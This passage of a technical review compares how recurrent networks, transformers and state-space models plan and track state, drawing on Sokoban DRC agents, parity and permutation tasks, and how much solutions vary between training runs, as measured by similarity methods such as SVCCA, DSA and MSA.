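Using more distinct layers worked better than repeating fewer of them. A single layer that ran nine times per move did worse than three layers that ran three times. Nine different layers that each ran once solved 94 per cent of the harder levels, compared with 91.5 per cent for the three repeated layers, although the nine-layer version learned more slowly at first.

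Guez and colleagues gave the trained networks extra time by making the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The DRCs solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels, although they received no new information. The ordinary LSTM did not improve.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained and released a three-by-three DRC with 1.29 million parameters. It solved 76.6 per cent of medium-difficulty levels, against 59.4 per cent for a ResNet with 3.07 million parameters. Six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent, and more than 16 lowered it slightly. Without extra time on the levels that required it, the network put its first box on a target about four steps too early. The extra time seems to have helped it avoid pushes that looked useful but blocked the rest of the level.

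The agent also found a way to get extra computing time by itself. Early in a level, it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Giving it six thinking steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of these early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in 60 per cent of levels. So most of the circling apparently served to give the network more time to compute.

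### Finding a plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to find out what happens during this time. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. One set of probes predicted, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. A second set predicted the agent's own movements. Both did far better than probes given only the board.

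Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of what the agent is going to do. Bush and colleagues watched paths on this map grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at once. In some levels, the map first showed a short route that was blocked, and a longer one then replaced it. Over five thinking steps, the map came to match the agent's later behaviour more closely.

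Since a probe can find information that the agent doesn't use, Bush and colleagues tested whether changing the plan would change the behaviour. They built levels with a short and a long route and altered the hidden state so that the probes would detect a plan to take the long one. When they altered the agent's planned movements in the last layer, it took the long route 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for random changes of similar size. For planned box pushes, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent. The effect was weaker in the first layer, where changes to planned box pushes succeeded 56.2 per cent of the time and random changes 31.5 per cent.

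Taufeeque and colleagues made similar changes on difficult standard levels, and their results show how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. F1 measures accuracy, with a score of 100 for perfect predictions.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Interventions that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent's movements | 72.3 | 7.1% |
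| Which box moves next | 74.2 | 5.5% |

The agent may still use the information when the figure in the last column is low, because Taufeeque and colleagues changed only one square at a time and left the old plan in the rest of the hidden state. The figure for box pushes rose to 82.5 per cent when they counted an intervention as successful if it could produce any of the three alternative directions without an obvious dead end.

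*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same team, traced how the network builds its plan. It found that 59 of the hidden state's 96 channels represent planned paths. Each channel has one number per square. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number means that the agent will push a box right from that square. Erasing what the 59 path channels carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3 per cent.

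The weights between the channels extend a path one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. This resembles tag propagation, except that each tag also has a direction. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight. At an obstacle, the channels take negative values, and the same weights pass these back along the path, erasing its last few moves and letting another route develop. When paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

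Exact tag propagation can follow a path of any length given enough steps, but the learned version can't. In the 2024 study, the network failed on zigzag levels of 16 by 16 squares or more, however many steps it ran. In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which made long paths more stable. The network, which had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, then solved a 40 by 40 level.

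### Is it search?

Bush and colleagues describe the process as planning that resembles a two-way search. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard for search, which requires the network to produce several candidate plans, estimate how well each would turn out, and choose the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that their network does not do this.

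Alternatively, training may have produced a set of heuristics, local rules for drawing and repairing paths that usually work but never compare whole plans. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored estimate of each plan's value and did not find one. The levels that needed more thinking time also did not tend to be those where A*, a standard search algorithm, examined more positions. A probe could read future box pushes from their ResNet with an F1 of 84.5, close to the DRC's score, even though the ResNet computes its plan afresh at every move in a single pass. A readable plan is therefore not a sign of repeated search.

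The evidence best fits the view that the DRC improves its plan through many local corrections but probably doesn't compare complete plans by their expected results. It does more than match familiar board patterns to moves, since that would not explain why it abandons blocked routes or improves with time. The competition between paths that the 2025 study found does select among alternatives, and the strength of a path's activity may act as a rough estimate of its promise.

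Bush and colleagues also report that the plans and the benefit from extra time emerged together. Over the first 50 million steps of training, networks with more readable plans gained more from the extra time. This is weaker evidence than the interventions, since both could rise simply because the agent was getting better at the game.

### More steps with the same weights

A DRC's hidden state lasts from one move to the next, so it's hard to separate the value of computing time from that of memory. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, used a network that avoids this problem. For every observation, its hidden state c starts at zero and goes through N updates before the agent acts:

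c′ = f·c + (1 − f)·u

Here f and u are computed from the observation and the current c, and f lies between 0 and 1. Nothing carries over to the next observation. Raising N adds computing time but no parameters.

The network was tested on 31 tasks. In Boxpick, an agent carries boxes to targets on a grid. In Lights Out, pressing a switch also flips its neighbours, and the agent must reach a given pattern. The rest were simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. Increasing the number of updates from one to ten raised performance by up to ten times on the hardest Boxpick and manipulation tasks, but only slightly on navigation. In many of the grid tasks, performance peaked at five updates.

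Ghugare and colleagues compared the ten-update network with a plain feedforward network of similar size and with a ResNet that had about five times as many parameters and used about twice the computation. The table shows success rates (%) at the end of training.

| Task | Recurrent, 10 updates | ResNet | Plain feedforward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxpick, 3 boxes, neighbouring areas | 99.7 | 99.7 | 60.5 |
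| Boxpick, 4 boxes, neighbouring areas | 99.6 | 98.8 | 34.1 |
| Boxpick, 1 of 4 boxes off target | 95.0 | 90.6 | 73.2 |
| Boxpick, 2 of 4 boxes off target | 98.9 | 82.5 | 64.3 |
| Lights Out, 3 × 3 | 100.0 | 84.2 | 0.5 |
| Lights Out, 4 × 5 | 72.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

The recurrent network clearly beat the plain one of similar size. Its lead over the ResNet was small or absent on three of the four Boxpick tasks, though it often learned faster. After a tenth of the training on four boxes, for example, it succeeded 88.0 per cent of the time and the ResNet 45.7 per cent. It had a large lead on the bigger Lights Out puzzle, which the ResNet hardly ever solved. It also did better than the ResNet on most tests where the tasks were longer than any in training.

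These results suggest that the network learned a more general procedure, but Ghugare and colleagues did not look inside it to identify one. They do prove that on some problems, policies with more computing time can do arbitrarily better. In a related proof, a policy with too little time matches the best policy on every training task, because there are few enough to memorise, but fails on longer tasks. The proofs use problems built for the purpose, so they don't establish that Boxpick or Lights Out behaves this way.

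The extra updates could also have helped indirectly, by making the agent explore better and collect more useful data. To check, Ghugare and colleagues trained passive agents on another agent's experience, as Ostrovski and colleagues had done. A passive agent with five updates did well on Boxpick even when an agent with only one update had collected its data. A one-update agent that learned from a five-update agent's data did worse than one that collected its own. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the network could compute. An LSTM block worked slightly better than theirs, but repeating a block of ordinary feedforward layers did not bring the same gains.

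Extra computing time also helped more at some moments than at others. On the four-box task, Ghugare and colleagues estimated how much reward an agent would lose by switching from five updates to one for a few steps. The loss peaked in the first half of an episode and fell towards zero once most boxes were in place. Their network can't take advantage of this because it uses the same number of updates in every state. The Sokoban agent does, crudely, when it walks in circles at the start of a level.

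## What attention and state-space models learn instead

Where a recurrent controller carries a hidden state, a transformer looks back at its stored observations. Suppose an agent walks past 100 numbered doors and must then name the colour of door 37. An attention layer computes a key, k, from each stored observation and a query, q, from the current one, both of them lists of numbers. The weight it gives to observation s is

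exp(q · kₛ) / (sum of exp(q · kⱼ) over all stored observations j)

If the keys reflect the door numbers and the query reflects the 37 in the question, nearly all the weight can fall on the observation of door 37, and the layer passes on that door's colour.

A recurrent or state-space controller has to store the colours before it is asked about a particular door, so its hidden state needs room for all 100. But that state stays the same size however long the walk is. An attention controller compares each new observation with all the earlier ones, so an episode of 1,000 steps takes about 500,000 comparisons and one of 2,000 steps takes about 2 million.

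A compressed state works well for running totals. A controller that has to report how many doors were red needs to store only one number, which it increases by one at each red door.

### Parity: flip a bit or count the ones

The parity task asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. It is like tracking a light switch, where a 1 flips the switch and a 0 leaves it alone. A recurrent controller can do this with a single number that starts at +1:

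h′ = h if o = 0, and h′ = −h if o = 1

For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the state goes −1, −1, +1, −1, and the final −1 means "odd". The rule is the same at every step, so it works for a string of any length.

A transformer with a few layers can't go through 100 bits one at a time. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that it can still compute parity in a single layer. Attention gives every bit the same weight, so its output is the fraction of 1s. For 1, 0, 1, 1 this is ¾, and multiplying by the length gives a count of 3. The feedforward part of the layer then determines whether the count is odd.

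A shortcut is a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the input. It can still be exactly correct. One shortcut, called an associative scan, works for any system with a finite number of states and a fixed rule for changing them. The network combines neighbouring inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. Seven rounds are enough for 100 inputs, because 2⁷ is 128.

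Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 such systems, using random strings of 100 inputs and giving the correct state after every input. For each system, the best of 20 runs was more than 99 per cent accurate, although training was unstable.

The parity networks were less accurate when the proportion of 1s differed from the even split in training. Counting the 1s would explain this, because only about one random 100-bit string in a thousand has more than 65, so a network that counts would have been trained on few strings with counts like 70 or 80. Liu and colleagues did not trace the count inside the network, however. Accuracy also fell sharply on strings longer than those in training. An LSTM stayed perfect in both tests.

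### What a linear memory can't track

Unlike the recurrent controller, the standard version of Mamba can't solve parity, even though state-space models also carry a hidden state. This is because it multiplies each entry of its state by a number between 0 and 1, and flipping a sign takes a multiplier of −1. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proved in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that a finite-precision linear recurrent network can't solve parity if its update matrices have only positive eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks certain directions). Mamba learned the task when they allowed negative eigenvalues.

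A state of two numbers can count 1s modulo 3 by rotating 120 degrees at each 1. This rotation requires each number's new value to depend on both old values. Mamba updates each entry of its state separately, so it cannot perform this rotation.

Multipliers between 0 and 1 are enough for many other tasks. To remember the latest cue, a controller can multiply its state by 1 at every blank, and when a new cue appears, multiply its state by 0 and add the cue. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, found that state-space models have simple, exact solutions to a class of tasks like this, which transformers struggle to represent exactly. A Mamba controller could therefore hold the cue in MemoryChain indefinitely but lose track of whether a light switch is on or off.

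The hardest cases are those where the order of events matters. If three balls are in the order a, b, c, swapping the first two positions and then the last two gives b, c, a, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives c, a, b. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) studies sequences of such rearrangements with five objects. It proves that S4 (an earlier state-space model) and Mamba face much the same limits as transformers. In the paper's experiments, S4, Mamba and transformers all failed to learn the task with a fixed number of layers, but a plain recurrent network learned it with one layer.

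The theoretical limit depends on an unproved assumption, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, using gates that check whether at least k of their inputs are 1. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, but each gate takes only two inputs. Tracking five objects through a sequence of rearrangements is as hard as any problem in NC¹. With a fixed number of layers, transformers and these state-space models can solve only problems in TC⁰, so if the two classes differ, they cannot track the objects over sequences of every length. This is compatible with the high accuracy that Liu and colleagues found at length 100, because a network with enough layers can handle any one length.

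Whether TC⁰ equals NC¹ remains open. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), from November, still calls the assumption that they differ the standard conjecture. Two major results in complexity theory that autumn do not settle it. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns how long a basic logic problem takes to solve, as the blog Computational Complexity reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In November, Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which the same blog explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

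Merrill and colleagues also showed that a model can avoid the limit if the current input o selects a full update matrix A(o), so that h′ = A(o)h. This matrix can swap two entries of the state h. The update is still linear in h, and a single layer of this kind learned to track the five objects.

### How trained networks track state

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined transformer language models that had learned to track rearranged objects. The models consistently used one of two mechanisms. Some carried out something close to an associative scan. Others first computed whether the overall rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, then used a scan to find the exact order. With five objects, the first step rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders.

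*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) measures how much data different architectures need to learn parity. It compares a transformer, an LSTM and a "dense" state-space model, which uses the update h′ = A(o)h, all trained on strings of varying length. The table gives the smallest number of training strings from which each model learned parity in at least one of 15 runs, so these are best cases.

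| Model | What training revealed | Up to 5 bits | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | final answer | 37 | 549 | not learned | not learned |
| LSTM | final answer | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| Dense state-space | final answer | 6 | 27 | 38 | 70 |
| Transformer | answer after each bit | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| LSTM | answer after each bit | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Dense state-space | answer after each bit | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

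When training gave the answer after each bit, longer strings helped the recurrent models, because each one contains more examples of the same flip. The transformer needed much more data as the strings got longer, even though the test strings were no longer than the training ones. (Letting it write out the intermediate answers after reading the whole string reduced its needs considerably.)

Ebrahimi and colleagues suspected that the transformer was learning each length separately. To check, they added up the data a model needs to learn each length alone and divided the total by the data it needs to learn all the lengths together. If nine lengths take 100 strings each alone (900 in total) but only 300 together, the ratio is 3, and what the model learns at one length evidently helps with the others. A ratio of 1 means that the model shares nothing it learns between lengths.

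On sums modulo 5, the LSTM and the dense model had ratios well above 1 when trained on either the final answer or the answer after each input. The transformer's ratio was about 1 or lower in every format. It fell to 0.28 when the transformer wrote out intermediate sums, which means that learning several lengths together was harder than learning them separately. Mamba was closer to the transformer than to the LSTM. The models with high ratios were also the ones that handled strings longer than any in training. A low ratio is indirect evidence that a model learns a separate mechanism for each length, since joint training could be less efficient for other reasons, but it is consistent with how the transformers fail.

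A transformer can also gain some recurrence by running the same layers repeatedly. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained networks to follow coloured balls through 2 to 10 swaps among five holders. One network ran a single layer once for each swap. Another had seven different layers, which took about the same amount of computation at the training lengths. Both were perfect on new sequences of 2 to 10 swaps. With 11 to 19 swaps, the looped network placed all five balls correctly 90.6 per cent of the time, compared with 28.1 per cent for the seven-layer network.

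A larger looped network got 35.1 per cent of sequences with 20 to 40 swaps entirely right, while a fixed network with 12 layers got none. Part of this advantage may come from computing for longer, because the looped network runs 20 to 40 times on these sequences, while the fixed one passes through its 12 layers once. Both kinds failed almost completely on sequences with 40 to 80 swaps.

The looped network's success also depended on how Jung and colleagues presented the task. They wrote each swap as a single symbol, with no label for its position in the sequence. Adding standard position labels cut the small looped network's score at 11 to 19 swaps from 90.6 to 18.0 per cent, and also spelling out each swap in several words cut it to 0.3 per cent. Repeating a layer therefore doesn't ensure that the network learns a rule it can keep applying.

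Other comparisons from 2026 give a similar ranking on parity, but not on every task. In *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026), plain recurrent networks stayed exact on longer strings in parity and counting in threes, Mamba's accuracy declined with length, and attention-based models failed. But the attention-based models did very well at checking whether parentheses match. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned the rearrangement task into code that occasionally prints the current state. Linear recurrent networks with suitable updates succeeded and transformers failed. Linear networks could do worse than nonlinear ones, however, when the changes to the state were partly random, so a linear memory that can track state exactly may still be at a disadvantage under uncertainty.

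### Memory and credit in agents

A task can require long-term memory without long-term credit assignment, or the reverse. In MemoryChain with 500 blanks, an agent has to remember the cue for 500 steps, but it is rewarded immediately after it answers. Suppose instead that an agent must pick up a key on its first step to open a door 500 steps later, and can see the key in its hand throughout. The agent has nothing to remember, but training has to credit the reward to an action taken 500 steps earlier.

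In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023) designed tasks that vary the demands on memory and credit assignment separately. Transformers helped agents recall observations from as many as 1,500 steps earlier, but they did not improve long-term credit assignment. This makes sense because attention gives the policy access to old observations but doesn't change the reinforcement learning algorithm, which determines how information about a reward reaches earlier actions.

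The term "credit assignment" can also refer to passing a gradient back through the hidden state, which shows what the controller should have stored. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) points out that processing sequences in parallel, as state-space models allow, makes this possible over long horizons. This helps with MemoryChain, but it doesn't directly show that picking up the key was a good action, because the effect of that action passes through the environment and the gradient doesn't.

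Newer work gives no general reason to prefer attention in agents. In their analysis of linear memory, Zhao and colleagues describe the impact of transformers in reinforcement learning as modest compared with supervised learning. They attribute this to transformers' lack of recurrence and the computation that attention requires over long histories. The GRU did best of the three memories compared in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, which is consistent with this. However, neither paper separates memory from credit assignment, so they don't show which of the two limits the transformers.

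### Averaging, fading and looking up

Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, give a more detailed account of what each architecture does well. In-context learning means picking up a pattern from the examples in the input, without any change to the weights. Here each example consists of a list of numbers x and a result

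y = x · θ + noise

The vector θ is fixed within each sequence but differs between sequences. At each step, the network predicts the next y. Its regret is its total squared error minus that of the best possible predictor.

The simplest attention layer, which leaves out the normalisation in the formula for door 37, does best by weighting all the examples in a window equally. The simplest state-space layer gives each example a weight that fades with age. Old examples are as informative as new ones, because θ never changes, but a fixed equal weighting works poorly early on. If the window is 10,000 examples long, each gets a weight of about 1/10,000, so after 100 examples the weights add up to only 1 per cent and the estimate of θ is far too small. A shorter window fixes this but averages away less noise.

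Over a long sequence of T examples, the best window for attention grows only in proportion to √T. Even with that window, attention's regret is at least 2/√3 times (about 15 per cent above) that of the state-space layer. The state-space layer gives older examples less weight, and no fixed weighting does better.

Full-size architectures can adapt their weights, so this result doesn't limit them. Arda and colleagues therefore trained a one-layer transformer and a one-layer Mamba-2 on two tasks, one where the ideal weights are equal and one where they fade. On both tasks, the transformer learned flatter weights and Mamba-2 learned fading ones. Mamba-2's regret was 1.9 times the transformer's when equal weights were ideal, and the transformer's regret was 4.3 times Mamba-2's when fading weights were ideal. Starting each network with weights that favoured the other pattern largely closed both gaps.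 So both architectures can represent either weighting, but they differ in their inductive bias.

Some differences came from capacity. In one task, each result arrived 16 steps after the numbers that produced it. Mamba-2 can match each result to its numbers with a short convolution, which combines recent inputs, and use its hidden state for the averaging. The transformer needs a long record of past observations to do both. The smallest transformer to reach a good score used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest Mamba-2 to do so.

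Attention did better when the network had to find an earlier item by its label, such as when recalling the colour of door 37. Softmax attention needs a width that grows only with log R to choose among R labelled items, because the labels just have to be distinguishable. A state-space model has to keep the items separate in its hidden state, so its width must grow roughly in proportion to R. As the number of labels rose from 8 to 128, the width the transformer needed stayed between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed rose quickly.

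### Do different architectures converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that differences in architecture matter less as networks grow, because larger networks trained on more varied data represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when one processes images and another processes text. The proposed explanation is that all these networks model the same world, and that the more tasks a network has to handle, the fewer representations will work for all of them. As evidence, the paper shows that items close together in one network's representation tend to be close together in another's. The agreement between vision and language models rose with scale but reached only about 0.16 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and the paper leaves open whether that counts as strong.

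In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) dispute the related assumption that better performance means better representations. They compared networks that produce the same image, some trained by gradient descent and others evolved in an open-ended search, and found that the two kinds were organised very differently inside. Identical outputs therefore don't guarantee similar representations. But producing one image is a very narrow task, so the result doesn't rule out convergence among large networks with broad training.

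Small artificial worlds allow a closer test because researchers can calculate what information an ideal predictor needs. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), networks predicted each move of a random walk on a grid from the moves before it. The walk had to reach a set endpoint after 20 steps, so the only useful information about the past was the walk's current position and the number of steps taken. Transformers and 60 LSTM and GRU networks all reached the lowest possible prediction error.

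The transformers' attention layer averaged the moves so far. After right, right, up, left, the average is ¼ of a step right and ¼ of a step up. Multiplying this by the time, four steps, gives the position, one step right and one step up. These averages and the time accounted for 86 to 99 per cent of the variation in the network's activity just after attention, and later layers turned them into a prediction. Position and time could also be read from the recurrent networks' hidden states, but there they were mixed with other information and accounted for only part of the variation.

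In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) merged the outputs of five independent random processes into a single stream of symbols. A network could track every combination of the five, which takes 242 dimensions, or each process separately, which takes 10. Transformers used about 11. Even when noise linked the processes and tracking them separately made predictions worse, transformers tracked them separately early in training.

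Plain recurrent networks and LSTMs showed the same tendency, and small plain networks closely matched the transformers. In wider plain networks, the activity spread over more dimensions. This doesn't fit the idea that different architectures learn more similar solutions as they get larger, although width in a toy network is a poor stand-in for the scale and varied data that Huh and colleagues have in mind.

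Two networks may use different algorithms even if their representations match perfectly. A recurrent network that flips a bit and a transformer that counts can both end with +1 for strings with an even number of ones and −1 for the rest, so their final layers would look the same. On a string of 100 bits with 80 ones, the transformer may fail where the recurrent network does not. Conversely, two grid walkers can hold the same position and time in differently arranged activity. We could test whether the recurrent networks add up moves one at a time by changing the stored position partway through a walk and checking whether later predictions shift by the same amount.

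## How much solutions vary within one architecture, and how the difference is measured

Networks with the same architecture can also learn different solutions. Two training runs that differ only in their random initial weights may produce networks as different as controllers A and B in the MemoryChain example. Researchers use the term "solution degeneracy" for the spread of solutions among networks that perform equally well on the same task.

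A difference between two architectures means little until we compare it with the variation within each one. Suppose architecture X learns solution 1 in 60 per cent of runs and solution 2 in the rest, while architecture Y has the proportions reversed. One X network and one Y network will differ 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but two X networks will differ 48 per cent of the time. Someone who trained one network of each kind and found a difference would therefore have learned almost nothing about the architectures. They would need many runs of each to see that the proportions differ.

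### Shared fixed points, different shapes

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained enough networks to make such comparisons. They used four recurrent architectures: the plain network, the GRU, the LSTM and a simpler gated network. They combined these with two activation functions (tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, and ReLU, which turns negative values into zero), three network sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. With 30 random starts for each of the 96 configurations, they had 2,880 networks per task.

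In one task, the three-bit flip-flop, each of three input channels occasionally delivers a +1 or −1, and the network must keep reporting the latest nonzero value on each channel. Maheswaranathan and colleagues first compared the geometry of the networks' hidden states, which is the shape the states trace as the inputs vary. Their main measure, SVCCA, takes the hidden states of two networks on the same inputs and keeps the principal components that account for about 95 per cent of the variation in each. It then finds the linear transformations that best correlate the two sets. The distance between the networks is one minus the average correlation. By this measure, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function.

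The dynamics were much more alike. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered values, at the corners of a rough cube. Unstable fixed points between them steered the state to the correct corner when an input arrived. To compare networks, the team nudged the hidden state away from each fixed point 100 times, recorded where it ended up, and built a graph of the routes between fixed points. These graphs were very similar across architectures.

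Results on the other two tasks were slightly more mixed. When networks had to produce a sine wave at a requested frequency, the hidden state of every network circled a single fixed point for each frequency. When they had to add up one noisy input and ignore another, they all formed an approximate line attractor, but its detailed structure varied with the activation function. The plain networks kept the running total along a single direction of the hidden state, while the gated ones spread it over several.

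The method leaves out some of the networks most likely to have unusual solutions. It can compare two graphs only if they have the same number of fixed points, so on the flip-flop task the team discarded networks with an atypical number, fewer than 10 per cent of the total. The finding of shared dynamics applies to the remaining networks.

On the study's adding task, SVCCA sometimes scored a trained tanh network as more similar to untrained networks than to a trained ReLU network. Geometric comparisons therefore need care, because they can reflect the activation function more than whether the network can do the task.

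### Solutions that differ only outside training

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) found much more variety in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*. They first trained a network of two units and four weights from 10,000 random initializations. The network's state begins at (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) after 10 units of time. Some networks learned to settle at a stable point near the target, some learned a limit cycle that passes near it, and others learned to pass through the target on their way back to zero. The training error depends only on the state at time 10, so it doesn't distinguish between these solutions.

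They then trained 400 plain recurrent networks on each of three larger tasks. One was the Ready-Set-Go task from the 2019 study, but with supervised learning and sample intervals of 20 to 50 steps. Each set of 400 included networks of four sizes, from 20 to 50 units, but even networks with identical settings learned different algorithms.

One network used separate regions of its hidden state before and after the Set cue. Another followed the same path in both periods. Its state begins something like a countdown from 50 at the Ready cue, and the Set cue moves it to another point on the path. If Set comes after 40 steps, the countdown is at 10, and Set has to move it back to 40.

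Both algorithms work on the training intervals but fail differently on longer ones. In the first network, the hidden state enters a limit cycle after Ready, so it eventually repeats and no longer shows how much time has passed. In the second, the countdown runs out before Set arrives, so the network responds too early.

Turner and colleagues classified all 400 networks by reducing each one to a small graph. Each node stands for a group of hidden states with the same output and the same possible pasts and futures, and each arrow shows where the state goes by itself or after an input. Four graphs covered 93 per cent of the networks on Ready-Set-Go and 88 per cent on a task comparing two intervals. On a task comparing the sizes of two pulses, even eight graphs covered only 69 per cent. The solutions mostly fall into a limited number of types, but one trained network doesn't represent them all.

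The team also trained 400 GRUs and 400 LSTMs on Ready-Set-Go. The most common GRU solution did not appear in any of the plain networks, but some other solutions appeared in all three architectures. So the architecture changed how likely each solution was but did not determine which one a given network learned. Deverett and colleagues found a counter in their LSTM agent, but an LSTM can learn Ready-Set-Go in several ways. Their agent succeeded on intervals beyond the trained range, so it cannot have learned a solution that fails on them.

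The 2019 and 2021 studies may have reached such different conclusions partly because Turner and colleagues tested their networks on unfamiliar inputs, which can reveal differences that the training inputs hide. The tasks may matter too. When Turner and colleagues tried the adding task from the earlier study, the networks varied in how accurately they handled unusual inputs but not in the kind of solution they learned. They suggest that the earlier tasks left less freedom because those tasks required an informative output at every step, whereas their own required one only at the end of the trial.

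One part of a solution can also be the same in every training run while another part varies. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms. In every run, the slowest rhythm had its own group of units, but the way the other three rhythms shared units differed from run to run.

### Measuring behaviour, dynamics and weights

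Huang and colleagues measure degeneracy separately at each of their three levels.

**Behaviour.** They double the length of the trial or the delay and take the standard deviation of the networks' errors:

σ = √[(1/N) × sum of (Lᵢ − L̄)²]

Here Lᵢ is the error of network i, L̄ is the average error, and N is the number of networks. Two networks can have the same error for different reasons, such as responding too early and responding too late, and σ would not show this. The result also depends on the test. In MemoryChain, controller B was trained with a delay of four blanks. It fails after five blanks but answers correctly after eight, because its hidden state then changes sign an even number of times.

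**Dynamics.** Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which compares how hidden states change over time. It has four steps:

1. Record the hidden states of both networks over time.
2. Join each state to several earlier ones to form a longer list of numbers. This helps a linear rule approximate nonlinear motion.
3. For each network, fit the matrix M that best predicts each list from the previous one.
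4. Rotate or reflect one matrix to match the other as closely as possible, and measure the remaining difference.

The distance is

d(M₁, M₂) = min over Q of ‖M₁ − Q M₂ Q⁻¹‖

where Q can be any rotation or reflection, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. We can try this on MemoryChain, skipping the second step. During the blanks, controllers A and C both follow h′ = h, so M is 1. Controller B follows h′ = −h, so M is −1. The distance is 0 between A and C and 2 between A and B, which matches our earlier judgement that only B has different dynamics.

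DSA can still be misleading in both directions, as Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, show. They start from a standard definition of equivalence, topological conjugacy: two systems are equivalent if we can relabel the states of one so that it follows the rule of the other. The relabelling need not be a rotation or reflection. For example, take a line attractor with x′ = x and y′ = ½y, and a second system with

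x′ = x + y, y′ = ½y

Defining X = x + 2y in the second system gives X′ = x + y + y = X, so the two systems differ only in their labels. But rotations and reflections don't change the size ‖M‖ of a matrix, and the two matrices have sizes of about 1.12 and 1.5, so the distance between them is at least 0.38.

DSA can also give a small distance for systems that are not equivalent, because the best Q may not correspond to any relabelling of states. Godara and colleagues propose a measure that searches only among relabellings. It detected equivalent systems that DSA missed, but in their tests the search always included the correct relabelling, and for a trained network with 128 units nobody knows in advance which relabellings to include.

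**Weights.** To compare the recurrent weight matrices W₁ and W₂, Huang and colleagues try to renumber the units of one network so that the matrices match as closely as possible:

d(W₁, W₂) = min over P of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖

Here P can be any reordering of the units. The formula leaves out the input and output weights, so it would put controllers A and C at distance zero even though those weights have opposite signs. It can also give a nonzero distance between networks that compute the same function. In a tanh network, we can reverse the sign of everything one unit receives and sends without changing the output, but this usually changes the distance. Doubling every weight in both networks also doubles the distance.

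### Combining geometry and dynamics

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, propose a measure called metric similarity analysis (MSA). It starts from how far the hidden state moves when the input changes slightly. For each possible direction of change, let r be the distance that the first network's state moves divided by the distance that the second's moves. At each input, the difference between the networks is

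d = 1 − (smallest r)/(largest r)

and MSA averages this over all inputs. Suppose the input consists of two angles. If the first network moves twice as far as the second when one angle changes, and equally far when the other does, then d is ½. If it moves twice as far in every direction, d is zero, because the measure disregards overall scale.

To include dynamics, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino treat time as another direction of change. With this change, r also compares how fast the hidden states move and how that motion relates to the stored information.

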